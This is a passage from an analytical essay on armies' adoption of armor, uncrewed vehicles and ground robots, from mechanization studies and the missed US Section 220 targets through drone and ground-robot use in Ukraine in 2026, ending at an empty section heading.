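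A study of 167 wars that began after 1917 compared how many soldiers each government had per armored vehicle in the year before the war. Armored vehicles included tanks, armored carriers and self-propelled guns, but not trucks. The least mechanized quarter of armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized quarter had between 11 and 108. Other things being equal, moving from the least mechanized quarter to the most mechanized halved the estimated probability of a government victory, for example from 40 percent to 20 percent.

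The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 7 percent to an 89 percent reduction. For wars since 1945, the estimated reduction is 61 percent, with an interval from 3 to 116 percent. The upper end of that interval is impossible, because a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Other factors had larger or similar estimated effects in the period since 1918. Foreign aid combined with a refuge across the border cut the government's chances by 87 percent, and being a foreign occupier cut them by 59 percent.

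The comparison between centuries is weaker evidence than the comparison between armies after 1917. Lyall and Wilson date the machine age from Cambrai, but most armies still depended on horses for decades afterward. Nationalism and mass literacy spread in the same years and could also have helped insurgents. The study uses foreign occupation as a stand-in for nationalism, a measure Lyall and Wilson call somewhat crude.

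The main criticism is that the number of vehicles matters less than how soldiers use them. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq, where regular rotations put differently equipped units in the same areas. They argue that researchers should always consider a force's equipment together with how it operates. A light unit that rarely leaves its base will learn very little, while a unit with heavy armor can still send its soldiers out on foot from small posts in a city. The armor may let them survive in districts where a light unit could not stay.

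If mechanized armies can't tell insurgents from civilians, they might be expected to kill more civilians. Mehrl (2023) tested this in *Rage and the Machines*, using new data for 1989 to 2016, and found no relationship between mechanization and the number of civilians killed. This is evidence against part of the argument, but it isn't conclusive. Machines may make an army more effective in combat but less well informed, and the two effects could cancel out. An army can also lose a war without killing an unusual number of civilians.

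Lyall and Wilson's evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that a more mechanized army is better at every task, but it is too imprecise to estimate from it how many wars governments lost because of their vehicles. Armies differ in how often they expect to fight insurgents, so they also have reason to buy different amounts of armor.

### Why armies stopped at different levels

By the late twentieth century most armies had motor transport, but they varied enormously in armor. An army of 100,000 would have about 120 armored vehicles at 834 soldiers per vehicle, the cutoff for Lyall and Wilson's least armored quarter, and about 9,100 at 11 soldiers per vehicle, the most armored end of their range. The army with 120 might have no horses, so a fully motorized army can look backward in a study that measures only armor.

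Wealth does not explain the differences well. Lyall and Wilson found almost no correlation between a state's mechanization and its power or type of government, and some of the most mechanized armies belonged to poor countries such as Angola, Yemen and Afghanistan. They argue that governments came to see armored forces as something a modern state should have, and that the United States and the Soviet Union built up allied armies modeled on their own. On this account, armies copied a standard model even when their most likely enemies were guerrillas at home.

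In *The Army You Have*, Sechser and Saunders (2010) examined why some countries mechanized more than others between 1979 and 2001, measuring mechanization by the mix of armored vehicles and manpower in each army. They found that armies responded to their own experience. One of the factors they tested was whether a country had recently lost or drawn a war against insurgents.

The effect depended on where the war was fought. *The new defense budget may change less than you think* (Saunders and Sechser, 2014) reports that countries that had recently failed against insurgents on their own soil were less mechanized, on average, than countries that had not. Those that had failed at home had put more into manpower, presumably to prepare for the next insurgency. Countries that had failed abroad were slightly more mechanized than the rest. A government can decide never to fight another war like the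 one it lost abroad, but rebels at home may return and could overthrow it.

They saw this pattern in the 2014 American defense budget, which cut the number of soldiers after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and favored air and naval weapons. They also warned that American presidents often order the kind of intervention that the army has stopped preparing for. The averages do not prove that defeat caused the change in any particular army, but the pattern is hard to explain if every army was moving toward the same level of mechanization and some were just late.

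Terrain and distance also affect how much of an army is armored. *The State of the US Army*, a publication of the US Army War College, reports that 11 of the American army's 31 active maneuver brigades were heavy in 2026, meaning built around tanks and tracked carriers. That is about 35 percent, roughly twice the armored share of the army's divisions in 1945. The United States could afford more heavy brigades, but it has to send its forces across oceans, and light infantry can fly to a crisis or fight in mountains and jungle. Russia can reach its most likely battlefields by rail, and its motor rifle brigades combine tanks with infantry in armored vehicles.

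A forecaster in 1945 could have correctly predicted the spread of engines and still badly overestimated the share of armored brigades. Trucks took over nearly all the work of horses, so the S-curve for motorization levelled off close to 100 percent. A forecaster who extended the wartime growth of armored divisions in the same way would have predicted an American army made up entirely of heavy brigades. Estimating the actual ceiling for armor would have required asking where the army expected to fight, against whom, and how it would get there.

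## 2000–2021: official targets for robot forces and how they turned out

In October 2000 the United States Congress set goals for fielding "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" in section 220 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001. A third of the aircraft in the deep-strike fleet, which attacks targets far behind enemy lines, were to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles were to be uncrewed by 2015. *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces* (O'Rourke, 2006) gives the full wording. Both goals included a share and a date, which the tank advocates of the 1920s seldom included together in their predictions.

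Section 220 was not strictly a forecast, because a legislature may try to push the services along by setting a goal it doubts they will meet. But officials soon began to predict that they would meet it.

The law counted operational vehicles, which made the ground goal harder than it sounds. Suppose an army has 9,000 combat vehicles and keeps each one for thirty years. It replaces 300 a year, or 4,500 in fifteen years. To have 3,000 robots in the fleet by then, it would have to make two of every three new vehicles uncrewed from the start. If the first usable robots arrived only in 2010, it could buy 1,500 by 2015, or 17 percent of the fleet, even if it bought nothing else. It could go faster only by retiring good vehicles early or by adding robots to its existing fleet, and both would cost more.

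Many later accounts of the law described an easier goal. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a study the Army had requested, said the law required one of every three future Army combat systems to be uncrewed. An army could make a third of its new designs uncrewed in a few years and still be decades away from a fleet that is one-third uncrewed.

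### Future Combat Systems

The Army expected to meet the goal through Future Combat Systems (FCS), which RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) calls the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned. FCS grew out of a 1999 plan by the chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, to make the Army light enough to send a brigade abroad in four days. New vehicles linked by a wireless network would replace the Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry carrier. The new vehicles would have less armor and rely on better information about the enemy to survive.

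Feickert (2005) lists eighteen systems in *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)*. They included eight types of crewed vehicle, four classes of drone and three types of ground robot: an armed vehicle, a load carrier called the MULE and a small robot. The rest were sensors, missile launchers and remotely controlled munitions.

In February 2003, A. Michael Andrews, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, said the Army would surpass the one-third mandate by the end of the decade. He expected about half the systems in the first stage of FCS to be uncrewed, according to Nextgov's *Common ground for unmanned vehicles*.

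Andrews's even split is close to the one in Feickert's list, where seven of the fifteen types of vehicle and aircraft were uncrewed. But four of those seven were aircraft. Only three of the eleven types of ground vehicle (27 percent) were robots, which is less than a third even in the program that was supposed to beat the target.

The FCS program could have succeeded completely and still missed the 2015 goal, because most of the Army would not have had FCS equipment. By 2005 the Army expected its first FCS brigade in 2014 and as many as fifteen eventually, in an active force of 43 to 48 brigades. If every brigade had the same number of vehicles and half of those in FCS brigades were robots, about 1 percent of the whole force's vehicles would have been uncrewed with one FCS brigade, and 16 or 17 percent with all fifteen. When Andrews spoke, the Army still hoped to start earlier, but it did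 not plan to finish converting its forces until about 2032.

The robots were also far from ready. In its study, the National Research Council warned that weaknesses in robotics research could disrupt the FCS schedule, which called for ground robots as early as 2010. The National Academies' summary of the study said it was unclear whether the technology could keep up. The Army had not yet approved any requirements for the robots, so the committee had to make up four plausible ones and judge the technology against them.

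The same study included a story set in 2025, in which ten networked robots guard a mountain pass 150 kilometers from their base. They ambush and destroy an infiltrating force, and one robot tows a damaged one back to base. The enemy doesn't jam the robots' radio links and, as in Fuller's imaginary battle of 1923, has found no way to counter the new machines.

In trials, ground robots could cross open country at only a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles, according to *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, a Pentagon test report for fiscal 2004. Prototypes of the FCS robots would not be available for testing until 2008 or 2009.

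DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, meanwhile offered a cash prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross the desert. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate* cites the one-third goal as a reason for choosing ground vehicles. In the first race, in 2004, no entrant got farther than 8 miles along the 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year, so the technology was improving fast. But the racers followed a marked route through empty desert, whereas a combat vehicle has to find its own way over broken ground while under attack.

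### Cancellation and a missed target

Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, announced in April 2009 that he wanted to cancel the crewed vehicles in FCS, and the Pentagon formally ended the program on June 23. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*, Gates thought the design left important questions unanswered and did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs and close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The program also did not include a role for the heavily armored trucks that were protecting soldiers there.

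Gates objected mostly to the crewed vehicles and wanted to give the robots, sensors and network to the rest of the Army sooner. According to RAND, the crewed vehicles had to weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them, which made heavy armor impossible. The audit agency GAO (2010) found that the Army had begun FCS without firm system requirements, mature technology or a realistic cost estimate. With these problems, the program could have failed even if it had included no robots.

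Even with the crewed vehicles gone, the Army had dropped the MULE and the armed robot that shared its chassis by the end of 2011. Ground robots had never received much of the money. The administration asked for $2.98 billion for FCS in fiscal 2010, of which $126 million, or about 4 percent, was for ground robots. Laird, in *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition*, reports that aircraft were due to get 93 percent of the Pentagon's $4 billion for uncrewed systems that year. That left less than $300 million for all systems on land and at sea.

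As the 2015 deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the service would fall well short. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reports that she called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. The American cavalry's reformers faced the same two obstacles around 1930.

There seems to be no official figure for the share the Army reached. For vehicles built to fight, the share must have been close to zero. The Army sent three small robots with machine guns to Iraq in 2007 but never bought armed robots in quantity.

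The Army deployed an estimated 7,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan to dispose of bombs, clear routes and scout, according to Federal News Network. Most were small machines that an operator steered from nearby. Congress's goal did not cover them because they did not count as combat vehicles. If they had counted, and all 7,000 had served at the same time, they would have made up a third of a fleet that also had 14,000 crewed vehicles.

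Bomb disposal suited the robots of the time. The robot moved slowly, the operator could watch it closely, and losing it was much better than losing a soldier. Convoy driving took longer to automate, though it had also looked easy. The Army began work on driverless supply trucks after insurgents started attacking convoys in Iraq. According to National Defense, the Army had still not used the trucks in combat after more than ten years of development and tens of thousands of test miles.

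In 2020, twenty years after Congress set the goal, the Army's chief of staff told senators it was "aggressively pursuing" ground robots that would work alongside crewed vehicles. Software had become much better at processing sensor data by then. But Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FedScoop that ground operations remained especially hard because cities are full of situations a system was not trained on. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Lowrance of the Army's AI task force agreed that the problem was "not solved" and said collecting and labeling the training data was very expensive.

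### The aircraft goal

The Pentagon had no uncrewed deep-strike aircraft when Congress asked for a third of the deep-strike fleet to be uncrewed by 2010. The Air Force and the Navy were each developing one, and in December 2002 the Pentagon merged the two projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), a fairly modest design grew into a large, long-range aircraft with a heavy payload, and its cost grew with it. The Pentagon cancelled the joint program in 2006 and left the Navy to continue with a version for aircraft carriers.

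Congress did not always fund what it had asked for. In late September 2006 it gave the Navy's program $100 million less than the Navy wanted. Less than three weeks later it passed a law requiring the Pentagon to assess its progress toward the Section 220 goals. O'Rourke was already warning that the Navy's strike drone and the Marine Corps' armed ground robot would probably fall far short of those goals.

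The law of October 2006 also required the Pentagon to prefer uncrewed systems in new programs. Anyone who wanted a crewed system would have to certify that an uncrewed one could not do the job. But the law could not make robots capable of the job, and it applied only to new programs, while most of the fleet came from older ones.

The strike drone never went into regular service. The 2012 report's inventory lists two of the Navy's aircraft, both for demonstration only. The Air Force also had 161 Predators and 54 Reapers, many of which carried missiles. They were slow and easy to shoot down, so they worked best against enemies without air defenses. Unless Predators and Reapers count as deep-strike aircraft, the uncrewed share of deep-strike aircraft in 2010 was zero.

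Yet uncrewed aircraft passed a third of all US military aircraft at about the same time. The Pentagon had 167 of them in 2002 and nearly 7,500 in 2010. Their share of the total rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 41 percent.

In that figure, a hand-launched Raven counts the same as a bomber, and Ravens made up more than 70 percent of the drones. Without the Raven and three other small types, about 800 drones remain, or roughly 7 percent of the fleet. These larger drones accounted for 8 percent of spending on military aircraft purchases in fiscal 2011.

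The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explain much of the growth. Commanders there wanted as many drones as they could get, mainly to watch roads and follow people for hours at a time. Emergency funds let them buy new models without the usual years of competition and testing. There was no such demand for the deep-strike drone, because neither war required aircraft to get past modern air defenses. Congress was right in 2000 that uncrewed aircraft would soon spread quickly, but it set its target for deep strike, which they were not doing ten years later.

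The Pentagon set another target before the first ones came due. Its 2006 defense review declared that 45 percent of the Air Force's future long-range bombers would be able to fly without a crew, according to Knight Ridder's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives*. The target had no specific date, so nobody can say when it has been missed. The Air Force could also meet it with bombers that were able to fly without a crew but always carried one.

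### Russia's 30 percent

In the mid-2010s Russian officials adopted a similar goal of having robots provide 30 percent of the country's combat power by 2025. Some accounts give the date as 2030, and some apply the percentage to weapons and equipment instead. "Combat power" has no standard unit, so almost any result could be counted as meeting the target.

The Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30-millimeter cannon and antitank missiles, was the machine most closely associated with the plan. Russia tried it in Syria in 2018, and a Russian military researcher described the results at a conference that year. Operators repeatedly lost contact with the robot, once for an hour and a half. They could control it reliably only within a few hundred meters, and it could not fire accurately on the move. The researcher concluded that such robots would not be able to carry out ordinary combat tasks for another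 ten to fifteen years. In 2021, when the army had thousands of tanks, the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced a first unit with twenty Uran-9s.

By 2025 Russia had therefore fallen far short of its target for armored robots. If CSIS is right that drones fly about four-fifths of the strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, the robot share of Russia's strikes had passed 30 percent long before then. But this was hardly a successful forecast, because the drones were mostly cheap, expendable aircraft that the planners had not had in mind, and Russia bought so many of them because of a war.

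### Forecasts of robots as soldiers

In January 2014, General Robert Cone, then head of the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, said the Army was considering cutting a brigade from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 and making up the difference with robots and other uncrewed machines. The Army was shrinking after two wars, and Cone pointed out that people were its largest cost. He also admired how the Navy had reduced its ships' crews.

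Cone measured the share by people replaced, which was only about 5 percent in the hypothetical brigade. To reduce the number of soldiers by 1,000, robots would have to take over the work of many more than 1,000, because the machines need operators and mechanics.

The Army's later work on driverless vehicles ran into this problem. A RAND study that FedScoop described in 2020 found that soldiers would still have to watch the road and take control when the software could not handle a situation. Konaev made the related point that a commander who no longer has to supervise every truck has less to think about, but someone lower in the chain of command has more.

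Cone gave no firm deadline and presented the cut as an idea under study, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction. But the Army did not adopt it. It was already adding a third combat battalion to most of its brigades, and in 2021 they still had more than 4,000 soldiers each.

In November 2020 General Nick Carter, the head of Britain's armed forces, told Sky News that by the 2030s the country could have an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots, but added "who knows?" It is too early to tell whether he was right.

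Carter's robots would also make up a quarter of the force, but unlike Cone's, they would be added to the existing soldiers. An army of 120,000 with 30,000 robots would have 90,000 people, and the British army had fewer than 80,000 trained soldiers at the time. A few months later, the government decided to cut the army to 72,500. With 30,000 robots added to an army of that size, robots would make up 29 percent of the total.

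Whether 30,000 robots is a large number depends on what Carter meant by a robot. If small drones count, it is modest, since Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and would get through 30,000 in less than a week. But 30,000 robots that each did the work of a soldier would be a larger change than any army has yet achieved.

Mick Ryan, then a major general in the Australian army, made the only prominent forecast of these years that underestimated how quickly armies would adopt robots. In 2018 he predicted that armies would have tens of thousands of ground robots by the middle of the century. They have fielded more than that since 2022, mostly in Ukraine, over twenty years earlier than he predicted. His estimate was reasonable at the time, because even the US Army, the world's richest, had deployed only about 7,000 small robots over the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

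| Forecast or target | What it counted | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 220, aircraft | Deep-strike aircraft, one-third | 2010 | Missed, with none in regular service |
| Section 220, ground | Ground combat vehicles, one-third | 2015 | Missed, with a share near zero |
| Andrews, 2003 | Systems in the first stage of FCS, about half | About 2010 | Missed, program cancelled |
| Russia, mid-2010s | Combat power, 30 percent | 2025 | Missed for armored robots, passed for strikes |
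| Cone, 2014 | Soldiers in a brigade, one-quarter | No firm date | Not adopted by 2021 |
| Ryan, 2018 | Ground robots, tens of thousands | About 2050 | Reached more than twenty years early |
| Carter, 2020 | Members of the army, one-quarter | 2030s | Not yet due |

The target shares mostly fall between a quarter and a half, although they measure quite different things. None seems to be based on a list of an army's tasks and an estimate of which ones robots could do. One-third is a convenient figure for a speech or a law because it sounds ambitious but leaves people in the majority. The retired American general Mark Milley also used this figure in 2024.

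### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Although Section 220 failed, Kott and Perconti (2018) concluded in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that military technology can be forecast fairly well fifteen or twenty years ahead. They collected predictions about land warfare technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think tank report, a magazine article, an Army study, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. They reduced these to 81 short statements, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided".

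Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about information technology (sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

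An earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 had found a similar gap. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. A possible reason, given in the study, is that computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967. An autonomous weapon combines computing with technology from other fields, so a forecaster should probably trust predictions about its software and sensors more than predictions about the vehicle that carries them.

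The scores measure whether a technology existed, not whether armies had adopted it. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built a complete system and proved it in tests, had offered one for sale, or was using one even experimentally, so one prototype was enough. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because, they argued, armies often wait to field a new weapon until they need it, so the number in service reflects politics as much as technology.

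Two of the statements show how much this choice matters. One was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew. Of the eight scientists who scored it, six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. The other was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and seven of nine scientists called it entirely true. Both describe machines close to those that Congress wanted for a third of the fleet by 2015. Forecasts about this technology therefore succeeded in one study, while the target for it was missed in the other.

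The score of 0.76 may also be somewhat generous. Kott and Perconti left out predictions too vague to check, and they did not count technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, so the score would have been the same even if all five sources had overlooked an important weapon. Both men helped run the Army's main research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. On the other hand, they removed the forecasters' caveats, so a writer who said only that something was possible could lose credit when it did not appear.

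Fye and colleagues (2013), whose results Kott and Perconti report, applied a stricter test to technology forecasts in general. Each forecast had to name a year, and its error could be no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. A goal set in 2000 for 2015 would pass if it were met between mid-2010 and mid-2019. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 percent of those for eleven or more years ahead did.

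The two studies scored forecasts differently and covered different time spans, so the gap between 76 and 14 percent does not show that military forecasters are five times as good as others. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, a forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020 could get full marks even if it arrived in 2005. Fye and colleagues would have counted that forecast as a miss because the technology came too early. They also excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, while nearly all the forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed were for at least twenty years ahead.

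Adoption forecasts can do better than 14 percent. TechCast, a long-running project, asks experts when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries, a threshold close to the one in Section 220. In its own reviews, the project found that ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years. But TechCast's team was checking its own record, and its experts were mostly predicting what businesses and households would buy. Unlike militaries, those buyers don't have to wait for a war to learn whether a product works or for a legislature to fund it.

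## 2022–2026: drones and ground robots in Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used drones mainly to find targets for artillery. From 2023, soldiers on both sides attached explosives to quadcopters costing a few hundred dollars and flew them into trenches and vehicles. Ground robots came later. One soldier estimated that only about a dozen Ukrainian units used them in late 2025. But in November 2026, ground robots carried out more than 31,000 missions.

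### Drone output and drone damage

Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Early in 2025, the defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, or more than 12,000 a day. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made over 1.5 million drones in 2024 and that its troops still did not have enough.

These figures count pieces of equipment, and both governments had reasons to quote high numbers. Ukraine wanted its allies to pay for drones that its factories could build but its budget could not cover. Putin was pressing officials and arms makers to raise output. The 4.5 million figure was a plan for only one type of drone, so it does not show that Ukrainian output doubled.

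Estimates of the damage done by drones come largely from officers with a stake in the answer. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, attributes up to 70 percent of losses of weapons and equipment to drones, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* takes its figure for Russia from the Russian colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, who says drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions and that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day.

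Both officers may have reason to give high figures, since Syrskyi's army depends on foreign money for its drones and Ishtuganov is deputy head of Russia's new drone branch. Their similar numbers are still some evidence, because they come from opposite sides. But both figures are upper limits, and they measure different things. Suppose a shell stops a tank and three drones then hit it before it burns. Drones account for three of the four fire missions, or 75 percent, but the artillery may deserve most of the credit for destroying the tank.

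Drones also film their own hits, while mines and shells usually leave no recording, so the records probably overrepresent drones. This is especially likely in Ukraine, where units log their missions in DELTA, a battlefield software system. By October 2026, DELTA held records of more than 3 million strike missions, and soldiers had entered 1.8 million mission results in September, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026). LB.ua does not break these numbers down by weapon.

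Drones look much less dominant when measured by personnel. Robert Brovdi commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch that Ukraine created in 2024. He has said that his troops make up about 2 percent of the country's defense forces and hit about a third of the targets. He has an obvious interest in that comparison too, and it leaves out the many drone crews who serve in ordinary brigades.

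### Ground robots on the last few kilometers

Armies needed ground robots because drones had made the roads dangerous. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that first-person-view drones have kept ordinary vehicles from carrying supplies and wounded soldiers in a wide zone along the front.

*Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies move through this zone. Large trucks unload well behind the front. Soldiers move the cargo into pickups, then onto motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry it on foot. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian scouts a pattern to notice. Robots mostly take over the last stages of this route. A typical one is a flat cart on tracks that carries 200 to 300 kilograms, with a soldier steering it remotely.

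| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Missions per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |
| September | about 28,500 | 949 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

The figures for January to August come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), which takes them from DELTA. The October figure comes from Farrell, and the November figure comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, which also gives a total of 203,019 for the eleven months. Subtracting the other months from that total leaves about 28,500 for September.

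Daily use of the robots more than quadrupled between January and November, but growth slowed from 26 percent in August to less than 5 percent in November. November is muddy in eastern Ukraine, so it is too early to tell whether use is nearing a limit.

The growth in the first half of the year came from new users. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 in about six months, according to Euromaidan Press's *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026). The average works out to about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the typical unit did not use its robots more than before.

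Some of the increase may also reflect better record-keeping. Units earn points for each successful robot mission they log and can exchange them for equipment in an online market run by Brave1, the government's defense technology agency. This gives them a reason to report trips, such as water deliveries, that they might previously have left unlogged. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* reports just over 2,900 missions in November 2025 and two and a half times as many in January 2026. Specialists at Brave1 check the entries, which should limit invented missions but would not correct for trips that went unlogged in 2025.

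### How much of the work robots do

In a few units, ground robots already do most of the supply work near the front. Bidochko reports that they handle up to 90 percent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and that the 3rd Assault Brigade says it uses them for every evacuation of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield. In November 2026 a battalion commander said robots handled about 80 percent of frontline logistics in the Third Army Corps, a formation of several brigades, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

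These figures are shares of tasks on only the most dangerous stretch of the route. Trucks still bring supplies to the rear depots. Heavy aerial drones are also an alternative to the robots, and Bidochko notes that these drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

These units are also unusual. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. At 250 kilograms a load, 300 tons would take 1,200 trips. That is about a sixth of all the robot missions that DELTA recorded that month, when 117 units were using robots. By November, Farrell found robot companies or battalions in almost every Ukrainian brigade. Earlier in the year, the battalion commander Andrei Kushniarou had told Euromaidan Press that most brigades lacked a working one.

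Ground robots do much less of the fighting. According to Bidochko, combat accounts for only 2 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground robot tasks, while supply and evacuation account for about 95 percent. An adviser to the commander of the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, said that 30 percent of the corps's drone fleet takes part in offensive actions. Both figures may be accurate, because the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of machines. An armed robot might wait days before firing, while a supply robot may go out every night.

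Some of the attacks have nevertheless worked. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view drones. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) calls it one of the war's more significant drone battles but points out that the vehicles needed human operators. In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers probably the first such surrender. That July a robot boat landed an armed ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit.

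In the autumn the Third Army Corps used robots in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive around Lyman that regained 277 square kilometers by the corps's own count. Ryan, the retired Australian general who in 2018 predicted tens of thousands of ground robots by mid-century, regards Vivaldi as evidence that robots are becoming essential to a successful ground attack. But infantry, artillery and aerial drones also took part, so the area gained does not show how much the robots contributed.

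Russia also uses ground robots, but their numbers are hard to establish. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 of them since January. Its General Staff had separately counted only 3,213 since 2022, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. One count may include damaged robots that the other leaves out. Either count suggests that Russia has fielded thousands of ground robots, few of them like the armored machines it had in mind when it set its 30 percent target.

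### The order for 50,000 robots

On April 27, 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the defense ministry and the General Staff to supply the army with at least 50,000 ground robots that year (Kizilov, 2026, *Zelenskyy orders supply of 50,000 ground robotic systems to military in 2026*). Progress toward that goal depends on whether one counts contracts, deliveries or robots in use.

Zelensky said the same day that Ukraine had already contracted 25,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy orders General Staff, Defense Ministry to review actual need* (2026). In July, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gave a lower figure of just over 22,000 contracted since January, still nearly twice the total for all of 2025. The president may have included orders that the ministry did not yet count as contracts.

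By mid-May units had ordered just over 3,000 robots through the ministry's online marketplace and received just over 1,000. These figures exclude robots that units bought directly from manufacturers, but Euromaidan Press still thought it unlikely that the army would have half of the 50,000 by the end of June. ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026), however, reports that Ihor Shmyrov, who runs Brave1's work on uncrewed platforms, said deliveries might exceed the president's target.

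Ukraine had several thousand ground robots at the end of September, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026). That number can be far below the number contracted even if factories deliver on time, because many of the new robots replace destroyed ones. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. At that rate, Ukraine would have lost about 6,800 robots in its missions from January to November 2026. Losses vary widely, though. Soldiers sent seven robots to rescue a comrade who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and only the last one got through.

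Developers told Euromaidan Press that the army should focus more on getting good machines and less on reaching the president's goal of 50,000 robots. Robots stored in a warehouse without batteries or trained operators would count toward that goal even though they would carry no supplies.

### A third of the infantry

Andrii Biletsky, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, plans to replace roughly 30 percent of the corps's infantry with ground robots by the end of 2026, according to his adviser Vladyslav Sobolevskyi. The plan does not cover the rest of the army.

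Accounts differ on the deadline. Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it* gives the end of 2026 in its headline and opening but "the end of next year" further down, which looks like an error. In June the corps's deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, set the deadline at autumn, according to 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026). By September the deadline was again the end of the year, and the share to be replaced had become about one-third of frontline personnel, according to a Reuters report that Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) summarizes.

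The corps does not seem to have published a count of infantry jobs that robots have taken over. The 80 percent share of frontline logistics suggests real progress, but it measures only supply runs, and infantrymen also keep watch, dig, search buildings and hold positions. If carrying supplies used to take a quarter of an infantry company's time, robots that did 80 percent of it would free a fifth of the company's hours. Those hours would be spread over everyone in the company, so the commander could not simply cut the number of soldiers by a fifth.

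The corps might not want to send anyone home anyway. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukrainian frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and that in some sectors no more than twelve soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometers of front. Suppose a brigade should have 1,000 infantry but has 600, and its robots do the work of 300. The brigade could say it had replaced 30 percent of its infantry without removing any soldiers, and it would still be 100 soldiers short.

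This shortage is probably the main reason adoption has been so fast in Ukraine. Livingstone cites an estimate that the army lacks 300,000 people. American cavalrymen between the wars resisted machines that would have taken away their men and regiments, whereas a Ukrainian commander who accepts robots is usually filling vacant positions.

Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, do not expect robots to replace infantry altogether in the near future. According to ForUA, they think ground robots cannot clear or hold territory by themselves and remain vulnerable to mines and drones. The fighting so far supports this view. Even after an attack carried out entirely by machines, soldiers usually move in if the army wants to keep the ground.

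### How many drones steer themselves

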